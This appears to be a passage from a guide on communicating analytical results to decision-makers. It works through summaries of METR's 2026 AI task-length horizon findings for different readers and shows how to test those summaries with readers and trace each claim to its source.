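In October 2005, the news covered bird flu heavily but gave few numerical estimates. Researchers asked 19 public health experts for the chance that the virus would spread efficiently between people within three years, and their median answer was 15%. The median among 18 experts in other fields was 60%. Fischhoff attributes this gap to the missing numbers. The survey can't prove that, because the two groups also differed in training, but it did reveal a gap that the public health experts could have corrected.

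A small test is more likely to find common misreadings than rare ones. The formula for cumulative risk also gives the chance of finding a misreading, with readers in place of years. With five readers, the team has an 83% chance of finding a misreading that 30% of people would make, but only a 41% chance of finding one that 10% would make. The committee considers most of these testing methods cheap and easy. If no intended reader has time, a colleague who did not work on the analysis can summarise it and answer a few questions.

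### Summaries for health officials

Understanding a summary does not always change what people do. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* (Petkovic et al., 2016) reviewed six randomised trials. Officials probably found summaries easier to understand than full research reviews, but the summaries made little or no difference to how much they reported using the evidence.

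In *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange strategies*, Maureen Dobbins and colleagues (2009) divided 108 Canadian public health departments into three groups. One had access to an online library of research, another also received short messages tailored to its work, and the third also had help from a specialist adviser. None of these strategies significantly changed how far departments reported basing decisions on evidence. But departments that received tailored messages adopted more of the recommended policies on healthy weight, and the effect depended on how much a department already valued research.

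In *Communicating Evidence-Based Information on Cancer Prevention to State-Level Policy Makers* (2011), Ross Brownson and colleagues gave each of nearly 300 US state policymakers one of four briefs on breast cancer screening. Legislators found the brief with statistics for their state most useful, while their staff preferred the one that combined a personal story with state figures. A team that tests a briefing only on staff may therefore choose the wrong version for the legislator. These trials concern familiar health programmes and relied mostly on officials' own reports, so they are weak evidence about AI. They still suggest that a team should judge a summary by what readers understand rather than whether they act, because many other things affect their actions.

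### Scoring predictions later

Scoring predictions against events shows whether the original estimates were accurate. The team records each prediction with a date and an agreed way to tell whether it came true. If the team also recorded what test readers of the summary expected, it can tell whether a poor decision came from the analysis or the summary. Keeping these records takes little work, but the results can take years to arrive.

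Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made such a prediction in January 2026. Cotra expected the longest task-length horizon on METR's software tasks to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and gave a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original figure. But METR had switched to harder tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is not exact, and a prediction should specify which test will settle it to avoid this problem.

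Scoring predictions works badly for rare events. If each of ten developers has a 2% yearly risk of a serious incident, there is an 82% chance of a year with no incidents. If each developer's risk is 10%, the chance is still 35%. One year without an incident is therefore weak evidence of which estimate was right, and the team will learn more by scoring predictions about capabilities and safeguards.

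### What METR measured in November 2026

The November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is a good test case because its main result is easy to misstate. The report found that public models had task-length horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder, mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

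METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, using an older set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which has roughly this form:

**Share of tasks completed = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)**

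Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, h is the model's horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model completes half the tasks. If k were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take people about seven hours.

"Half" is an average across tasks. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help with only some of the failures. The hours are how long a task takes a person who is new to the project. Models usually finish several times faster, and an employee who knows the project might too.

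The 27 hours is a rough estimate. In a March note on the older set of about 230 tasks, METR (2026) said the uncertainty was often a factor of two in both directions. The same margin would give a range of about 13 to 54 hours. METR also found that using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set are estimates rather than measurements.

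The growth rate seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) changed METR's assumptions about human times in several ways. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

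The doublings also do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Models do worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's older ones.

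The gap may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's data were 33 times the horizon OpenAI saw internally and 41 times Google's. This compares extrapolations with results on different kinds of task, so it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but an executive still needs to know about the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met its standard for employees.

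### Three versions of the result

All three drafts open with the same two sentences, which serve as a short common core. The lab leader is deciding whether to approve a stronger model for internal use:

> METR estimated in November 2026 that the best public AI model completes about half of the checkable, mostly software tasks that take skilled people 27 hours. Its earlier estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two either way. This task length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, so it could reach 54 hours by mid-March. METR did not test our safeguards. Before approving a stronger model, we should check that monitoring still works on tasks that long.

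The executive is deciding whether to give long projects to an AI agent:

> METR estimated in November 2026 that the best public AI model completes about half of the tasks in its tests that take skilled people 27 hours. These are mostly software tasks with checkable results. METR's earlier estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two either way. The figure does not cover most office work, and models did worse on tasks needing judgment. Separately, Epoch AI found that none of six models met its standard for employees. Trying an agent on your own work first would help you decide whether to rely on it.

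The legislator is drafting a bill with limits based on what models can do:

METR estimated in November 2026 that the best public AI model completes about half of the checkable, mostly software tasks that take skilled people 27 hours. Its earlier estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two either way. The 27-hour figure does not measure danger or job losses. The length of tasks that the best models complete about half the time has been doubling about every 3.6 months, so the bill needs a way to update its limits, because a limit written for today's models could be outdated before it takes effect.

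Tracing the claims shows that several do not come from the November report:

| Claim | Version | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Half of tasks that take 27 hours | All | Kinniment and colleagues |
| Uncertain by a factor of two | All | METR, on the older tasks |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | Lab leader, legislator | Kinniment and colleagues |
| 54 hours by mid-March | Lab leader | Arithmetic, if the trend continues |
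| Worse on tasks needing judgment | Executive | Newsroom America |
| None of six models met the standard | Executive | Hong |
| A limit could soon be outdated | Legislator | Inference from the growth rate and the usual pace of legislation |

The original analysts should check the factor of two most carefully, since only they can judge whether it suits the new tasks. METR has not approved these drafts, so a team that wanted to use them would have to ask METR for approval.

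Comparing the drafts shows that the executive's leaves out the growth rate, which would matter to anyone signing a two-year contract. Its last sentence should read, "Try an agent on your own work before relying on it, and repeat the trial every few months, because capability is growing quickly." The lab leader's draft needs an expiry date too, and mid-March is sensible.

The team would then show each draft to about five suitable readers and ask:

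- Out of ten 27-hour tasks of this kind, how many would you expect the model to finish? (About five.)
- How long would the model take? (The draft does not say.)
- Does the figure apply to your own organisation's work? (Not without a trial.)
- What would you do next?

If several readers answered "27 hours" to the second question, the team could add that the hours are a person's working time, not the model's. The team could also score the forecast of 54 hours in March, if METR still used the same tasks.

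### Two versions that fail

"AI can do three days of work unaided" is a misleading summary of a 27-hour result, even though 27 hours is a little over three eight-hour days. "Can" leaves out that the model fails half of the tasks, "work" covers far more than checkable software tasks, and "unaided" wrongly suggests that METR measured how long a model runs alone. Tracing the claim to its source would catch all three errors. An executive who believed it might hand over ten such projects without checking them and get about five that worked.

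Published versions make similar mistakes. Faisal's headline refers to "a Week's Worth of Human Work", although 27 hours is about two-thirds of a 40-hour week, but it also adds that AI "still fails the judgment test". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people reposting METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, which METR did not measure.

A reassuring version can be just as wrong, such as "AI still fails half of long tasks, so there is no need to act yet." The claim about failures is close to METR's result, but nothing in the report supports the conclusion. Someone misusing a model can discard its failures and keep its successes, especially when the answers are easy to check. The sentence also leaves out the growth rate. A lab leader who read it might put off testing the monitoring until a stronger model was already in use.

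### Errors the checks cannot catch

A faithful summary of a wrong analysis is also wrong. If METR did give its harder tasks to more skilled people, all three drafts would repeat a mistaken growth rate and still pass the first four checks. Scoring might eventually expose the problem, but not if later tests had the same bias. An independent team would have to repeat the measurement with different people and tasks.

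The checks also don't test whether the analysis addressed the reader's question. Every sentence in the opening of the 2007 Iran estimate matched the analysis behind it, but the opening answered a narrower question than the one policymakers were asking. METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 covered the model's effect on AI research, and METR stated that it did not assess the model's alignment. A legislator worried about models that escape control could read a perfect summary of the evaluation and learn almost nothing about that danger. Asking test readers what else they wanted to know may reveal the gap, but filling it requires a new analysis.

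Readers who have already decided may correctly answer every question about what the summary means and then use it only to defend their position. The National Academies committee warns that people tend to hear what they want to hear when the wording leaves any room. Clearer wording can reduce that, but it cannot make a lab leader reconsider a release date that the company has already announced. The analyst can at least ask beforehand which result would change the decision and, if the answer is "none", brief someone else who has a say in it instead.
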